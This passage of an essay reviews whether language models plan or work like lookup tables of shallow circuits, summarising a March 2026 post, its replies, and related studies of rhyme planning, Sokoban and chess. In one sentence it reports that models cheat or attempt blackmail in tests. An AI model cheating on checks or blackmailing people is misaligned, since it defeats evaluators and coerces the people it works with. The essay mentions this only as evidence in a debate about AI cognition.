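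*What's the plan?* reports more general success. In many models, adding a signal to the inner states could change the rhyme or the answer to a question. The two results may be compatible, because adding a strong signal shows that a model can respond to a plan, while replacing its own states tests whether it normally relies on one.

### Tables of shallow circuits

Some people think that language models are closer to look-up tables than to planners. In *LLMs as Giant Lookup Tables of Shallow Circuits*, a post from March 2026, the author says that in 2019 they would have expected systems as capable as today's to be ruthless and almost uncontrollable optimisers, yet current models seem to have "capable behavior without apparent agent structure".

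According to the post, a model stores an enormous number of circuits, which are small computations that take only a few steps in sequence. The circuits share parameters, and one circuit's output can be another's input. A quick process recognises features of the problem and selects the circuits to use. Such a model is not an ordinary look-up table, because it looks up short calculations instead of actions. In the counter game, it would be like a player who recognises which moves are legal and picks the right formula from a large stock.

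The author's evidence comes from watching models work. After a failure, a model often seems to try another strategy without using what went wrong to form a better one. When models cheat or attempt blackmail in tests, their actions look to the author like one more thing to try, not part of a larger plan. These observations fit the theory, but a poor planner might behave the same way, and the post reports no interventions that could distinguish the two explanations. The author describes their position as 55 per cent "LLMs are agents" and 45 per cent "LLMs are stochastic parrots", and admits that long written reasoning complicates this account.

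Several people who replied accept much of the description but reject the conclusions. One points out that people also rely mostly on shallow heuristics. Another observes that enough simple circuits can be combined into almost any program, so the shallowness of the parts doesn't show that the whole can't plan. The author had also suggested that a model can pass only about ten bits from one step to the next, through the token it has just written, but a commenter answered that later steps can also read many of the inner states from earlier ones. The couplet experiments support the commenter, since a rhyme chosen at the line break can influence a word that the model writes much later.

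One commenter suggested why training might favour shortcuts. A mutation affects an organism over its whole lifetime, so evolution favours abilities that are useful in many situations. Training adjusts a network's parameters to do slightly better on each example, which may favour narrow improvements. This suggestion fits a 2025 study by Nikankin and colleagues, cited by Sandmann and colleagues, in which networks solved arithmetic problems with many heuristics instead of one general method. But the Sokoban network learned by similar small adjustments and still developed plans.

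*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) states a related idea in a form that is easier to test without looking inside the model. On this theory, a model can do a task if it has trained on similar enough tasks, and fails otherwise. A task's rarity should therefore predict a model's failures better than it predicts a person's. In the essay's example, "chmess", a version of chess with slightly altered rules, should give a model more trouble than it gives a human chess player.

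A network could fail at chmess and still look ahead in chess. Leela has dozens of components that follow the ordinary movements of knights, bishops and rooks, and if the knight moved differently, many of them would presumably need retraining.
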